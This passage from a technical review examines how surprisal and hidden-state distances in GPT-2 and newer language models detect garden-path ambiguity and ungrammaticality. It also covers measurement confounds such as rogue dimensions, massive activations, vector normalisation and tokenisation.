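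| Unambiguous | When the dog struggled the vet took off the muzzle. | The coach thought the player tried to show off all the time. | The horses ridden past the barn fell into a ditch. |
| Blocked | When the dog scratched his owner the vet took off the muzzle. | – | – |

The blocked form gives "scratched" an explicit object, so "the vet" can't be its object. Every form also has a version that adds a cue to the right reading: a comma in NP/Z sentences, "that" in NP/S sentences, and "that were" or "who were" in MV/RR sentences. Jurayj and colleagues call this version "negated", though it contains no negative word.

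They ran GPT-2 on each form with and without the cue and subtracted the average vector from the hidden states. Without this step, the cosine similarity between almost any two GPT-2 states is close to 1. For each pair of matching tokens, they computed the Manhattan distance, the cosine similarity and the difference in surprisal. As before, the hidden-state measures apply one word earlier than the surprisal difference.

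On average, the cue changed both the hidden states and surprisal more in garden-path sentences than in the other forms. By all three measures, the cue made the least difference in NP/S sentences.

The control results were less clear. Adding a comma to the blocked sentences changed little, but adding one after verbs like "struggled" had a larger effect. In MV/RR sentences, the cue also had a substantial effect when the verb was unambiguous, as in "ridden". This fits what Futrell and colleagues found with "given", and it may be that an unambiguous verb form doesn't fully rule out the other reading for a language model.

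Manhattan distance varied least from sentence to sentence, which Jurayj and colleagues count in its favour.

Their stronger claim is based on individual sentences, mainly "The captive walked into the dark cave lit by torches tried to escape". The main verb is "tried", and someone else walked the captive into the cave, but "walked" looks like the main verb at first. The unambiguous version uses "taken" instead of "walked".

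At "torches", the word before "tried", the hidden states with and without the cue were nearly at right angles. The surprisal difference rose sharply at "tried", so all the measures agreed here. The Manhattan distance had already risen at "cave", where the cosine similarity also dipped, though less than at "torches". But the surprisal difference did not rise correspondingly at the next word, "lit".

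Jurayj and colleagues explain that "lit" could have been the main verb, and so the disambiguating word, as in "The captive walked into the dark cave lit the torches". The word "by" rules this out, so the garden path never occurs. They think the hidden states reflected the possible garden path and surprisal didn't, because surprisal depends on a word that actually triggers the effect.

The paper describes two similar cases. "The horse raced past the barn filled" could continue "with tractors", as in the paper's data, or "her trainer with admiration". After "The lawyer handed the report", "littered" could describe the report, as in "littered with profanity", or be the main verb, meaning that the lawyer littered in the street. In both sentences, the hidden-state measures changed before "filled" or "littered", but surprisal showed no matching effect.

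### What changed at "cave"?

The hidden state at "cave" can't depend on "lit", which comes later, so it would be the same in the shorter sentence "The captive walked into the dark cave tried to escape", where "cave" comes directly before the disambiguating word, "tried".

The rise at "cave" is therefore an ordinary garden-path effect caused by "walked". The sentence could end at "cave" without the cue, but still needs a main verb with it. "Lit" doesn't add to this difference and is a poor word for detecting it, because it can describe the cave in either version. "Tried" would be a better test word, and GPT-2 has already computed its probability at "cave", along with that of every other token.

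The following probabilities are invented, but they show how this can happen.

| What follows "cave" | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| The clause ends or continues (a full stop, "and") | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A main verb ("tried", "was") | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| "lit" | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Anything else | 0.17 | 0.17 |

"Lit" has the same surprisal, 6.6 bits, in both versions. But a main verb is 36 times as probable with the cue, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions is about 0.53 bits. The ambiguity is easy to see in the output at "cave" if one looks at more than one word.

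A fair comparison would therefore use two measures taken at "cave", the distance between the hidden states and the divergence between the full next-token distributions. Jurayj and colleagues instead compared a distance at "cave" with the probability of a single word after it. To explain such spikes, they suggest that before "tried" GPT-2 probably predicts punctuation or a conjunction in the garden-path version and a verb in the version with the cue, a difference that would appear in the next-token distributions.

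Whether the hidden states could show anything more depends on the layer. The paper doesn't name one, but it refers to "the hidden states from which next word likelihoods are computed", which suggests the final layer. At that layer, the full next-token distribution contains nearly all the information in the state. A middle layer could contain more, such as a distinction that matters only for later words. Showing this would require two contexts with nearly the same next-token distribution but different hidden states, followed by different predictions later. The sentence about the captive isn't such a case if GPT-2's predictions at "cave" differ as Jurayj and colleagues' account implies.

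The finding about variability has a separate problem, because the measures have different units. Suppose the Manhattan distance averages 4,000 in garden-path sentences and 3,500 in unambiguous ones, with a standard deviation of 400 in each group, while the surprisal difference averages 5 bits in the first group and 0.5 bits in the second, with standard deviations of 3 and 1. The distances look much steadier because they vary by only about a tenth of their average. But the two groups are 1.25 standard deviations apart in distance and about 2 apart in surprisal, so surprisal separates them better. A sum over hundreds of coordinates also tends to vary little relative to its size, whatever it measures. A better test would be to count how often each measure is larger for the garden-path sentence than for its unambiguous partner.

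Another difficulty is that the cue moves every later word one or two positions to the right, which changes the position vectors. The unambiguous sentences contain the same shift, but subtracting their distances only partly removes its effect. If the ambiguity raises a coordinate by 3 and the shift lowers it by 2, that coordinate adds only 1 to the Manhattan distance in the garden-path sentence, while the shift alone adds 2 in the control. The ambiguous sentence would then appear to have the smaller effect.

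Finally, the evidence for unrealised ambiguities comes from three sentences, all of the MV/RR type. Jurayj and colleagues don't report how often the distance rises where there is no such ambiguity, so we can't tell how many false positives the method would produce. They acknowledge that more work is needed on what each measure responds to.

The examples do show a weakness in how surprisal is usually applied. A researcher who looks only at the words that occur in the text can miss an ambiguity that none of those words tests. Hidden-state distance can be computed at every position without choosing a test word, but so can a comparison of full next-token distributions.

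### Sampling continuations

Another method looks for the ambiguity before the disambiguating word without using hidden states. In *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, Aina and Linzen (2021) gave language models the beginning of a sentence and generated 100 completions per prompt, sampling each token from the model's own probabilities. After "The employees understood the contract", for example, a full stop would make the contract an object, while "would be changed" would make it a subject. A separate parser classified the completions, and its labels for the NP/S sentences agreed with a linguist's 99% of the time.

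The smallest GPT-2 used the reading in which the noun is a subject in an average of 27% of its completions on 20 NP/S prompts, but only 3% on 20 NP/Z prompts. If the earlier formula held exactly, probabilities of 0.27 and 0.03 would imply garden-path effects of 1.9 and 5.1 bits. When the prompt contained "that" or a comma, nearly all the completions used the right reading.

Aina and Linzen then compared the two methods on the NP/S sentences. The more often GPT-2 produced the subject reading, the smaller the surprisal difference at the disambiguating word (a rank correlation of −0.70, compared with −0.81 for a recurrent network). The ambiguity was thus visible in the output before the disambiguating word, and surprisal at that word ranked the sentences similarly.

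Some completions revealed a problem that surprisal at one word would not. Given "As the couple danced the tango began", GPT-2 continued with ", the paparazzi swooned". The word "began" shows that the tango is a subject, but the completion adds another main clause, as if the sentence still lacked one. About 25% of GPT-2's completions had this blended structure when the prompt included the disambiguating word but no comma, compared with only 0.01% when it included both.

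Sampling can reveal more than the next-token distribution at a single position because each sampled token goes back into the model, so information stored in earlier layers can affect later words. Sampling also does not require a matched sentence for comparison. One could test for the ambiguity at "cave" by sampling continuations from that point and counting how many add a main verb.

Sampling can miss unlikely readings. A reading with a probability of 1% has about a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 samples. The sampling settings also affect how often each reading appears. Restricting GPT-2 to its more probable tokens reduced the share of subject readings from 27% to as little as 22%.

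Cao and Schuler (2025), in *Are Larger Language Models Better at Disambiguation?*, sampled completions to test whether models abandon the wrong reading once the text has ruled it out. They tested five decoder families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2, on 30 prompts like "The householder told the builder that he had arranged to pay that the bill". The words "that the bill" must begin what the householder told the builder, so a grammatical completion needs a verb for "the bill", such as "was fair". A completion like "in two weeks" follows the wrong reading, in which the bill is the thing to pay.

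Larger models produced fewer grammatical completions, but this doesn't prove they were worse at revising their analysis. In a follow-up test, Cao and Schuler removed the words that made the sentence grammatical, leaving "The householder had arranged to pay that the bill". Larger models were more likely to continue as though the second "that" were a typing error, while smaller ones tended to ignore the earlier text and begin a new clause. The smaller models may have done better on the original prompts only because they relied less on the beginning of the sentence. In a third test, the models chose between "himself" and "herself" at the end of a disambiguated sentence. Larger models again did worse, but the trend was weak.

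### Extracting parses from hidden states

The distance between hidden states doesn't show which reading a model favours. In *Incremental Comprehension of Garden-Path Sentences by Large Language Models*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2024) tried to identify the favoured reading with a probe that turns hidden states into parse trees. They divided 24 NP/Z sentences into five chunks each and ran the probe after each chunk. In a typical sentence, a man hunted while a deer ran through the woods.

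The probe learns a linear transformation that places grammatically related words close together, then connects all the words with the shortest set of links. Li and colleagues counted a success when "deer" switched from the object of "hunted" to the subject of "ran".

| Model | No comma, after "ran" | No comma, at the end | Comma, after "ran" | Comma, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3 of 24 | 4 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
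| RoBERTa-large | 7 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 12 of 24 | 15 of 24 |

These results suggest that GPT-2 rarely revised its analysis without a comma, but the probe may exaggerate the failure. In a decoder, the hidden states at "hunted" and "deer" stay the same after "ran" is added, so the distance between them can't change. The link between them can disappear only if later words form a route made entirely of shorter links. RoBERTa reads in both directions and recomputes every hidden state when a chunk is added, so its tree can change more freely. GPT-2 also reached the right tree in only half the sentences with a comma, where the grammar was clear from the start.

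Li and colleagues also measured surprisal. Without the comma, it rose modestly at the disambiguating chunk in all four models they tested, and it still rose in GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 when the comma was included. But they compared different words within a sentence, and "ran" could be more surprising than the preceding words for reasons unrelated to the ambiguity. Futrell and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the same word in both versions of a sentence.

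They also asked each model whether the man hunted the deer. Without the comma, all four models still favoured "yes" after "ran", which suggests that the first reading persisted. But "yes" isn't clearly wrong, because the sentence doesn't specify what the man was hunting, and a deer running through the woods nearby is a reasonable guess.

### Newer studies

The closest follow-up to Jurayj and colleagues is Storer and Zimmerman's *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement* (2026). They fed sentences to RoBERTa one word at a time and recorded how the vector for a single token changed as each word was added. A classifier trained on these paths distinguished garden-path sentences from their controls with about 98.5% accuracy, and 99.8% on a separate set of sentences. When they shuffled the steps of each path and retrained the classifier, accuracy fell to about 56%.

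Storer and Zimmerman take this drop as evidence that the classifier relied on the shape of the path rather than on the extra word in the controls. But shuffling also hides the position of the extra word, so the test doesn't fully separate the two explanations. Storer and Zimmerman included no counterpart to the "struggled" sentences and left the comparison with surprisal for later work. RoBERTa isn't a decoder, so its results may not carry over to GPT-2.

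Baitalik and Datta (2026), in *Garden Path Recovery in Causal and Masked Language Models*, measured both surprisal and hidden-state distance in GPT-2 and GPT-2-medium, using 100 pairs of sentences. The surprisal effect was positive for all three types of garden path and by far the largest for NP/Z. Excluding the embedding layer, the cosine distance at the disambiguating word peaked on average at about layer 5 of 12 in GPT-2 and layer 17 of 24 in GPT-2-medium. Hidden states in the middle layers might contain information that the output doesn't yet show. But Baitalik and Datta measured the distance after the model had processed the disambiguating word, and they didn't check whether it revealed ambiguities that surprisal had missed.

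In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) found that small decoders have internal features for both readings of a garden-path sentence.

*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) provides the best evidence on larger models, covering 24 open models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters. To examine how a garden-path sentence affects the text after it, Ding gave each model a sentence like "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", then compared the probabilities of two ways to begin the next sentence: "While the nurse washed the baby" and "While the nurse washed, the baby". The version without a comma treats "the baby" as the object of "washed".

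The controls followed the same design as those of Futrell and colleagues, with and without a comma and with an intransitive verb ("slept") in place of "hunted". After subtracting their effects, Ding found that the garden-path sentence raised the log-odds of the object reading by an average of 0.72 nats across 22 models, so the wrong reading still influenced the models after the text had ruled it out. The increase was 76% of the effect of a sentence in which the deer was the object.

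Ding also tested whether punctuation could explain the effect, since a model might have learned from the first sentence that the writer leaves out commas. The test compared "the deer" with "they", which can't be an object, and left out the comma in both cases. The difference was still 0.47 nats, most of the original effect.

Ding also measured how strongly each model expected an object immediately after "hunted", by comparing the probability of "the" with that of a comma. This expectation predicted the later influence of the wrong reading in all 22 models, but it correlated only weakly with the surprisal effect at the disambiguating word (median 0.22). Aina and Linzen had found a much closer relationship, but in NP/S sentences and with completions that began after the noun. In Ding's NP/Z sentences, surprisal at "ran" was a poor guide to this expectation, which the probabilities two words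 earlier measured directly.

Ding detected the surviving reading's influence from output probabilities in the sentence after the garden path. Hidden states then helped to locate that reading. Later words can still draw on the states at "the deer", which the model computed before "ran". When Ding replaced those states in the models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, almost all of the influence disappeared.

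## How much depends on the choice of distance, layer and baseline?

Anyone who compares hidden states has to choose a distance, a layer and a token to represent each word, and decide whether to rescale the vectors first. Each choice can change the result. Jurayj and colleagues chose Manhattan distance because a few of GPT-2's coordinates have extreme values, but this reduces the influence of those coordinates without removing it.

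### A few coordinates can dominate

The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of about 0.9999, so they seem almost identical. Without the first coordinate, they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine similarity is 0. The Manhattan distance is 2 in both cases, because the two vectors have the same first coordinate.

If the first coordinate of the second vector changes from 100 to 90, the Manhattan distance becomes 12, and 10 of that comes from the changed coordinate. The Euclidean distance rises from 1.41 to 10.10, and the same coordinate contributes 98% of its square. So a coordinate that is large but constant adds nothing to the Manhattan distance. A coordinate that varies a lot dominates it, though less than it dominates the Euclidean distance.

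Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, looked for such coordinates in the smallest GPT-2 and three other transformers, all with 768 numbers per hidden state. In GPT-2's last layer, random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia had an average cosine similarity of 0.885, and three coordinates contributed 97% of it. They call these coordinates rogue dimensions. In these models, rogue dimensions accounted for most of the anisotropy, which is the tendency of hidden states to point in similar directions.

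A high average cosine similarity would matter little if the rogue dimensions were constant, since the other coordinates would still determine which pairs were more similar. To test this, Timkey and van Schijndel removed three coordinates from GPT-2's last layer and recalculated every similarity. The new values explained only 23% of the variance in the original cosine similarities, and 33% when they used Euclidean distance. They didn't test Manhattan distance.

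The rogue dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text, but setting them to zero in GPT-2's last layer barely changed the next-token distribution. This undermines Jurayj and colleagues' explanation of why surprisal varied so much between sentences. They cite Timkey and van Schijndel for the view that next-word probabilities depend heavily on these dimensions, but the experiment showed nearly the opposite.

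### Extreme values in current models

Newer models have similar outliers, which researchers now usually call massive activations. A common definition is a coordinate that exceeds 100 and is more than 1,000 times the median size of the numbers in its vector. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026), Chen, Tian and colleagues found massive activations in 20 of 24 recent models. In one hidden state of Qwen3-8B, the largest number was 17,664 and the median was about 3. The maximum differed greatly even between models of the same size. It was about 700,000 in Gemma 3 27B and below 1,000 in Qwen3.5 27B.

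Unlike GPT-2's rogue dimensions, massive activations affect only a few tokens. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) notes that they often occur at the start of a text, at full stops or at line breaks. A comparison at "vet" may avoid them, but they can still distort the mean that a researcher subtracts. If one token in 100 has a value of 10,000 in some coordinate, and the rest average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the overall mean is 100. Subtracting it gives the ordinary tokens values near −100, which makes them look alike. It is safer to leave out the extreme tokens when calculating the mean.

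Anisotropy is also common in newer models. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) studied 21 decoders and found average cosines between random hidden states of 0.86 to 0.99 in the layers they examined most closely. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, two directions contained 98% of the variance. Yet in such layers, a probe restricted to the high-variance directions did no better than chance at identifying which of ten languages a text was in, while a probe given all the other directions was correct 96% to 99% of the time. A distance dominated by the two highest-variance directions would therefore capture almost no information about the language.

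Language models can also work without outliers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, suppressed massive activations by changing the normalisation, without making the model's text predictions worse. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model that did not develop the usual outliers because its developers trained it with a different optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights). Two models could therefore predict text equally well but have quite different raw distances.

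### Centring, standardising and whitening

Researchers can adjust hidden states before comparing them. Centring subtracts the average vector, calculated over many tokens. Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Suppose the first coordinate in the earlier example has a mean of 95 and a standard deviation of 5, and the other two each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

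| Treatment | The two vectors | Cosine similarity | Manhattan distance | Share of distance from first coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (100, 1, 0) and (90, 0, 1) | 0.9999 | 12 | 83% |
| Centring | (5, 1, 0) and (−5, 0, 1) | −0.96 | 12 | 83% |
| Standardising | (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1) | −0.50 | 4 | 50% |
| Removing the first coordinate | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0% |

Centring turns near-identical vectors into near-opposites, but the first coordinate determines the cosine before and after. Centring doesn't change Manhattan distance, because subtracting the same vector from both states leaves their difference the same.

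Jurayj and colleagues centred their hidden states but did not standardise them. Timkey and van Schijndel found that centring alone didn't help in GPT-2's last layer, where the rogue dimensions vary too much. Standardising worked better, bringing cosine similarities closer to people's ratings of word similarity in almost every layer of the four models.

Whitening goes further by also removing correlations between coordinates. If μ is the average hidden state and Σ is the covariance matrix, the whitened state is

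z = Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ)

If two coordinates always rise and fall together, standardising counts the same change twice. Whitening corrects this, but it also magnifies directions that hardly vary, which may be mostly noise. It also needs a lot of data, because the covariance matrix for 1,600 coordinates isn't invertible unless it comes from at least 1,601 hidden states, and a reliable estimate takes many more. Jurayj and colleagues' 83 garden-path sentences would supply only about 830 hidden states if they averaged ten tokens each.

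Manhattan distance has some independent support. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 measures of sentence similarity on 19 models and checked them against labelled sentence pairs. In the nine models with the most concentrated variance, including GPT-2, Manhattan distance raised the rank correlation with the labels by an average of 0.028 over cosine, and comparing the rank order of the coordinates raised it by 0.053. In the other ten models, no measure improved on cosine by a useful amount.

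In the nine models whose variance is concentrated in a few directions, Parupudi found that removing the ten directions with the most variance helped more than changing the measure. It raised cosine's correlation from 0.324 to 0.417. It also eliminated most of the other measures' advantage over cosine, which removing ten random directions did not do. In the ten models with more evenly spread variance, the top directions contained useful information and removing them made cosine slightly worse, so no treatment is right for every model. These tests concern meaning rather than grammatical ambiguity.

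### Raw distances have no common scale

Hidden states usually get longer as they pass through the layers. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that their length grew by a factor of 4.3 across the layers it analysed in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. The distances between hidden states grow too, even where normalisation makes the extra length almost irrelevant to the model's later computation. Dividing each distance by the average distance between random pairs of hidden states in the same layer gives a fairer comparison between layers.

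Another problem with Manhattan distance is that rotating the hidden states can change it without changing surprisal. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that one can rotate all the hidden states of a transformer and adjust its weights to compensate, leaving the output, and therefore every word's surprisal, unchanged. (Models with GPT-2's type of normalisation first need rewriting in an equivalent form.) The rotation also preserves Euclidean distances and cosines, but not Manhattan distances. For example, the difference between (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) is (0, 1, −1), which gives a Manhattan distance of 2. Rotating the last two coordinates by 45 degrees turns this difference into (0, 1.41, 0), which reduces the distance to 1.41.

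With 1,600 coordinates, the same Euclidean distance can correspond to Manhattan distances that differ by a factor of up to 40. A trained model's coordinates aren't arbitrary, since outliers tend to occur in the same few coordinates. But a Manhattan distance of 4,000 in one model and 2,000 in another doesn't show that the first model distinguishes the sentences more strongly.

### Layers, sub-words and positions

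The effect of the rogue dimensions also varies by layer. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the three coordinates with the most variance, the remaining coordinates explained 97% of the variance in Euclidean distances in GPT-2's layer 11, but only 0.2% in layer 9. Sun and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, massive activations appear in the seventh layer and the last two layers cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In other models, including Gemma, these activations grow gradually and often peak late.

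Barenholtz's results show how much an effect can depend on such choices. At each word, Barenholtz fits a straight line to GPT-2's hidden states at the preceding words, extends it by one step and measures the distance between the predicted state and the actual one. Barenholtz then tests whether surprisal and this distance together predict reading times on garden-path sentences better than surprisal alone. The table gives the improvement in AIC, a measure of fit that includes a penalty for extra predictors.

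| Layer | Preceding words used | Improvement in AIC |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 10.7 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 7 | 31.4 |
| 12 | 5 | 56.4 |

Barenholtz focuses on the three-word version in layer 6 and says it consistently outperformed longer windows, but the seven-word version did better here. The search covered two layers, three window lengths, and both straight and curved fits, for up to 12 combinations. The three-word result had a p-value of 0.00037, or about 0.004 after multiplying by 12 to correct for the search. The search alone therefore probably doesn't explain the effect, but the effect's size clearly depends on the settings.

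When a word has several tokens, the distance also depends on which of them are used. GPT-2 splits "matron" into "mat" and "ron". In "I was a matron" and "I was a mat", the hidden states at "mat" are identical because the tokens up to that point are the same. Comparing the first token of each word therefore gives a distance of zero, while comparing the last gives a positive distance. Barenholtz used the last token, and Timkey and van Schijndel averaged over all of a word's tokens when they compared word meanings.

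Positional encoding, the method a model uses to represent word order, may also matter. GPT-2 uses position vectors, while the Pythia models use rotary encoding, which applies position-dependent rotations inside the attention calculation. Barenholtz found that larger movements of the hidden state from one word to the next predicted faster reading in GPT-2 after controlling for the other measures, but slower reading in Pythia. Barenholtz attributes the reversal to the different encodings, but the models also had different training data.

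Length can distort comparisons too. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measured the similarity between English text and code in several programming languages. In Qwen2.5-Coder, this similarity tracked the average length of the code, with a rank correlation of up to 0.96 in some layers. Differences in length could therefore largely explain the apparent relationship between languages.

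### Surprisal has measurement problems too

In *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, Oh and Schuler (2024) found a flaw in the usual way of calculating a word's surprisal, which is to add up the surprisals of its tokens. In models such as GPT-2, the space between two words belongs to the token that follows it, so when the model predicts "mat", it hasn't yet predicted whether the word ends there or continues as "matron".

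Suppose that after "I was a", the token "mat" has a probability of 0.01, and "ron" then has a probability of 0.9. "Matron" gets a probability of 0.009, slightly less than the token "mat", even though "matron" is a much more likely word than "mat". If the remaining 0.1 all goes to tokens that begin with a space, the whole word "mat" should have a probability of only 0.001. This correction raises the surprisal of "mat" from 6.6 to 10.0 bits and lowers the next word's surprisal by the same amount.

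The general correction multiplies the word's probability by

p(space after the word) / p(space before the word)

where p(space) is the total probability of all tokens that begin with a space. This matters for garden paths, because a missing comma is often what makes them ambiguous and a comma has no space before it. In one of Oh and Schuler's sentences, GPT-2 strongly expects a comma after "room", but the next word is "turned". The usual method adds the surprise at the missing comma to "turned", while the correction moves it to "room". In 24 sentences of the NP/Z type, the correction reduced the predicted slowdown in reading at the two words after the disambiguating word.

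The same correction could affect the sentence about the captive in the dark cave, where Jurayj and colleagues saw a rise in distance at "cave" but no matching rise in surprisal at "lit". Suppose GPT-2 gives punctuation after "cave" a probability of 0.6 without the cue and 0.05 with it, and all other tokens begin with a space. The corrected surprisal of "cave" would then be about 1.2 bits higher without the cue, so surprisal would show a difference at the same word as the hidden states.

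Pimentel and Meister (2024) independently derived the same correction in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*. When they repeated two earlier analyses with it, the measured values changed significantly but the conclusions did not.

Whole-sentence scores depend on whether one sums or averages the surprisals. Suppose a sentence has nine tokens and a total surprisal of 45 bits, and the same sentence with a comma has ten tokens and a total of 47 bits. Adding the comma raises the total but lowers the average from 5.0 to 4.7 bits per token. Neither score is a good measure of ambiguity at one word.

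A word's frequency also contributes to its surprisal. We can separate the two parts:

surprisal = −log₂ p(word) − log₂ [p(word | context) / p(word)]

A word's surprisal depends on how common the word is overall and how much the context changes its probability. A one-in-a-million word has a surprisal of about 10 bits even when the context makes it 1,000 times more likely, while a one-in-a-hundred word has only 6.6 bits when the context doesn't change its probability. Comparing the same word in two versions of a sentence cancels the effect of overall frequency, which is why the standard garden-path test makes that comparison.

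A sentence can have a different surprisal in a paragraph than on its own, because earlier sentences are also part of the context. In Ding's experiments, one garden-path sentence changed the probabilities in the next.

Still, surprisal gives a researcher fewer analyses to search for an effect, because there is no layer or distance to choose. With 12 layers, three distances, three treatments (none, centring and standardising) and two choices of token (first or last), a researcher could analyse the same hidden states in 216 ways. If there were no real effect and each test had a 5% false-positive rate, the expected number of false positives would be about 11. Surprisal allows only four analyses, using first-token or whole-word values with or without the space correction, so the expected number would be 0.2. Both methods equally allow a researcher to search through models and test sentences.

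### Controls for a fair comparison

The sentence "When the dog scratched the vet took off the muzzle" can illustrate the controls that a comparison of the two methods needs.

- Measure both at the same word, such as "vet". The word should also have the same position number in both versions. "When the old dog scratched the vet" and "When the dog scratched, the vet" achieve this, assuming one token per word.
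- Use the full next-token distribution at "vet", not just the probability of "took".
- Insert an unrelated word. Adding "old" lengthens the sentence without resolving the ambiguity. If it moves the hidden state at "vet" as much as the comma does, the comma's effect is not good evidence of ambiguity.
- Repeat the test on an untrained model. With small random weights, GPT-2 gives every token a surprisal of about 15.6 bits, so surprisal shows almost no garden-path effect. Its hidden states still change when a comma is added, and any such change can't reflect knowledge of English. Arbitrary labels serve a similar purpose in tests of probes.
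- Fix the layer in advance, along with the distance and any rescaling. One can choose them on half of the sentences and test them on the other half. A layer that works in one model may not suit another, since Chen and colleagues found that even within one family of models, extreme values can peak in early, middle or late layers.

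## Which method better detects ungrammatical and implausible sentences?

Grammaticality is easier to test than ambiguity. Linguists have labelled many thousands of sentences as acceptable or unacceptable, so researchers can score each sentence by its probability or with a probe and count how often the scores agree with the labels. But nobody knows how ambiguous a garden-path sentence should be for GPT-2, so it is hard to say whether surprisal or hidden-state distance measures ambiguity better.

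Probes usually do better than probability when the sentences have nothing in common. Their advantage is smaller on minimal pairs, and in some models probability does better. Probability also detects implausible sentences better than a probe trained on grammar does.

### What the probability of a sentence measures

"The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but it is short and contains a mistake that people often make. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, compare it with a grammatical sentence twice as long, about a key too rusty to fit into its keyhole. They cite a ratio of 146 trillion, or 47 bits, between the probabilities that GPT-2 gives the two sentences. (They print the grammatical sentence as the more probable one, presumably by mistake, since they use the example to argue that probability and grammaticality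 can conflict.)

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain such cases with a simple model of how text arises. A writer has a message and usually expresses it grammatically, but sometimes makes an error. The message covers both the meaning and the choice of wording, so each message has exactly one correct sentence. The probability of a sentence s is then

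P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m)

where the sum runs over all messages m, and g is 1 if the writer follows the grammar and 0 if not. If errors are rare, this simplifies. For a correct sentence s with message m, and a version s′ of it with one error,

log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log(ε/K)

where ε is the probability of an error and K is the number of different errors the writer could have made.

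Suppose that ε is 1/100 and K is 10, so an error adds about 10 bits of surprisal. Suppose also that a message about one moon emerging has a surprisal of 25 bits, and a message about several moons has 40. Then "The moon emerges" has a surprisal of 25 bits, "The moon emerge" has 35 and "The moons emerge" has 40. The ungrammatical "The moon emerge" is more probable than the grammatical "The moons emerge" because people rarely write about more than one moon. GPT-2 also assigns a higher surprisal to "The moons emerge" than to "The moon emerge".

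When both sentences in a minimal pair express the same message, the log probability of that message, log P(m), cancels when the two sentences' scores are compared, leaving only the effect of the error. The comparison fails if the pair also changes the message. For example, "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical and "He went to the store herself" isn't, but a model could reasonably give the second sentence a higher probability because "he" is much more common than "Cordelia".

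Hu and colleagues tested the theory on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As they had predicted, the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair correlated strongly, but less so when the sentences differed more in meaning. The difference in log-probability also correlated with the difference in people's ratings of the two sentences.

They then mixed all the English sentences together and measured how well probability separated the grammatical ones from the rest. They used AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B assigned the grammatical sentence a higher probability in about 80% of the minimal pairs, but the AUC for the mixed sentences never exceeded 0.75.

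This was the best result from five scores, some of which corrected for the effects of length and word frequency on the total log-probability. The average per token corrects for length, and the syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR) corrects for frequency as well:

SLOR = (1/N) Σ [log p(token | context) − log p(token)]

Here N is the number of tokens. SLOR measures how much, on average, the context raises each token's probability. The average log-probability and SLOR did better than the other scores, but neither removes the effect of an unusual message.

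Some linguists, including Evelina Leivada, object that people can judge a sentence without seeing a matched alternative, so a model that needs one does not have the same ability. Hu and colleagues reply that their theory predicts poor separation between the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, even for a model with good knowledge of grammar. Poor separation is therefore not evidence that a model lacks this knowledge, but probability alone can't establish whether the model can judge single sentences.

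A third option is to ask the model whether a sentence is grammatical. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, found that the answers were generally no better than direct comparisons of probability, and often worse. A model's probabilities can reflect grammatical knowledge that is missing from its answers.

### A probe trained on scrambled sentences

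Wang and colleagues tested whether hidden states separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than probability does. They used six models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, with about 1 to 9 billion parameters. All were base models, which have had no further training as chatbots.

For training data, they collected 50,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and from books on Project Gutenberg, and damaged a copy of each by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring tokens. One damaged sentence was "She bursts into tears fringe and walks away". They checked a sample with Claude Opus 4.6, which classified about 94% of the damaged sentences as unacceptable.

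The probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state h at the last token, which is usually a full stop:

p(grammatical) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. Wang and colleagues standardised the hidden states and chose the layer that did best on a held-out part of the training data. For Llama-3.1-8B, this was layer 11 of 32. Their probability score was the average log-probability per token.

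The comparison of the two scores used three English benchmarks. BLiMP contains 67,000 minimal pairs built from templates, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". CoLA has 10,657 individually labelled sentences, and SyntaxGym has 2,412 sentences in matched groups. The table gives approximate ranges across the six models.

| Test | Measure | Probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
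| BLiMP, in pairs | Accuracy | 0.75–0.80 | 0.80–0.88 |
| BLiMP, mixed together | AUC | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA | AUC | 0.64–0.69 | 0.75–0.82 |
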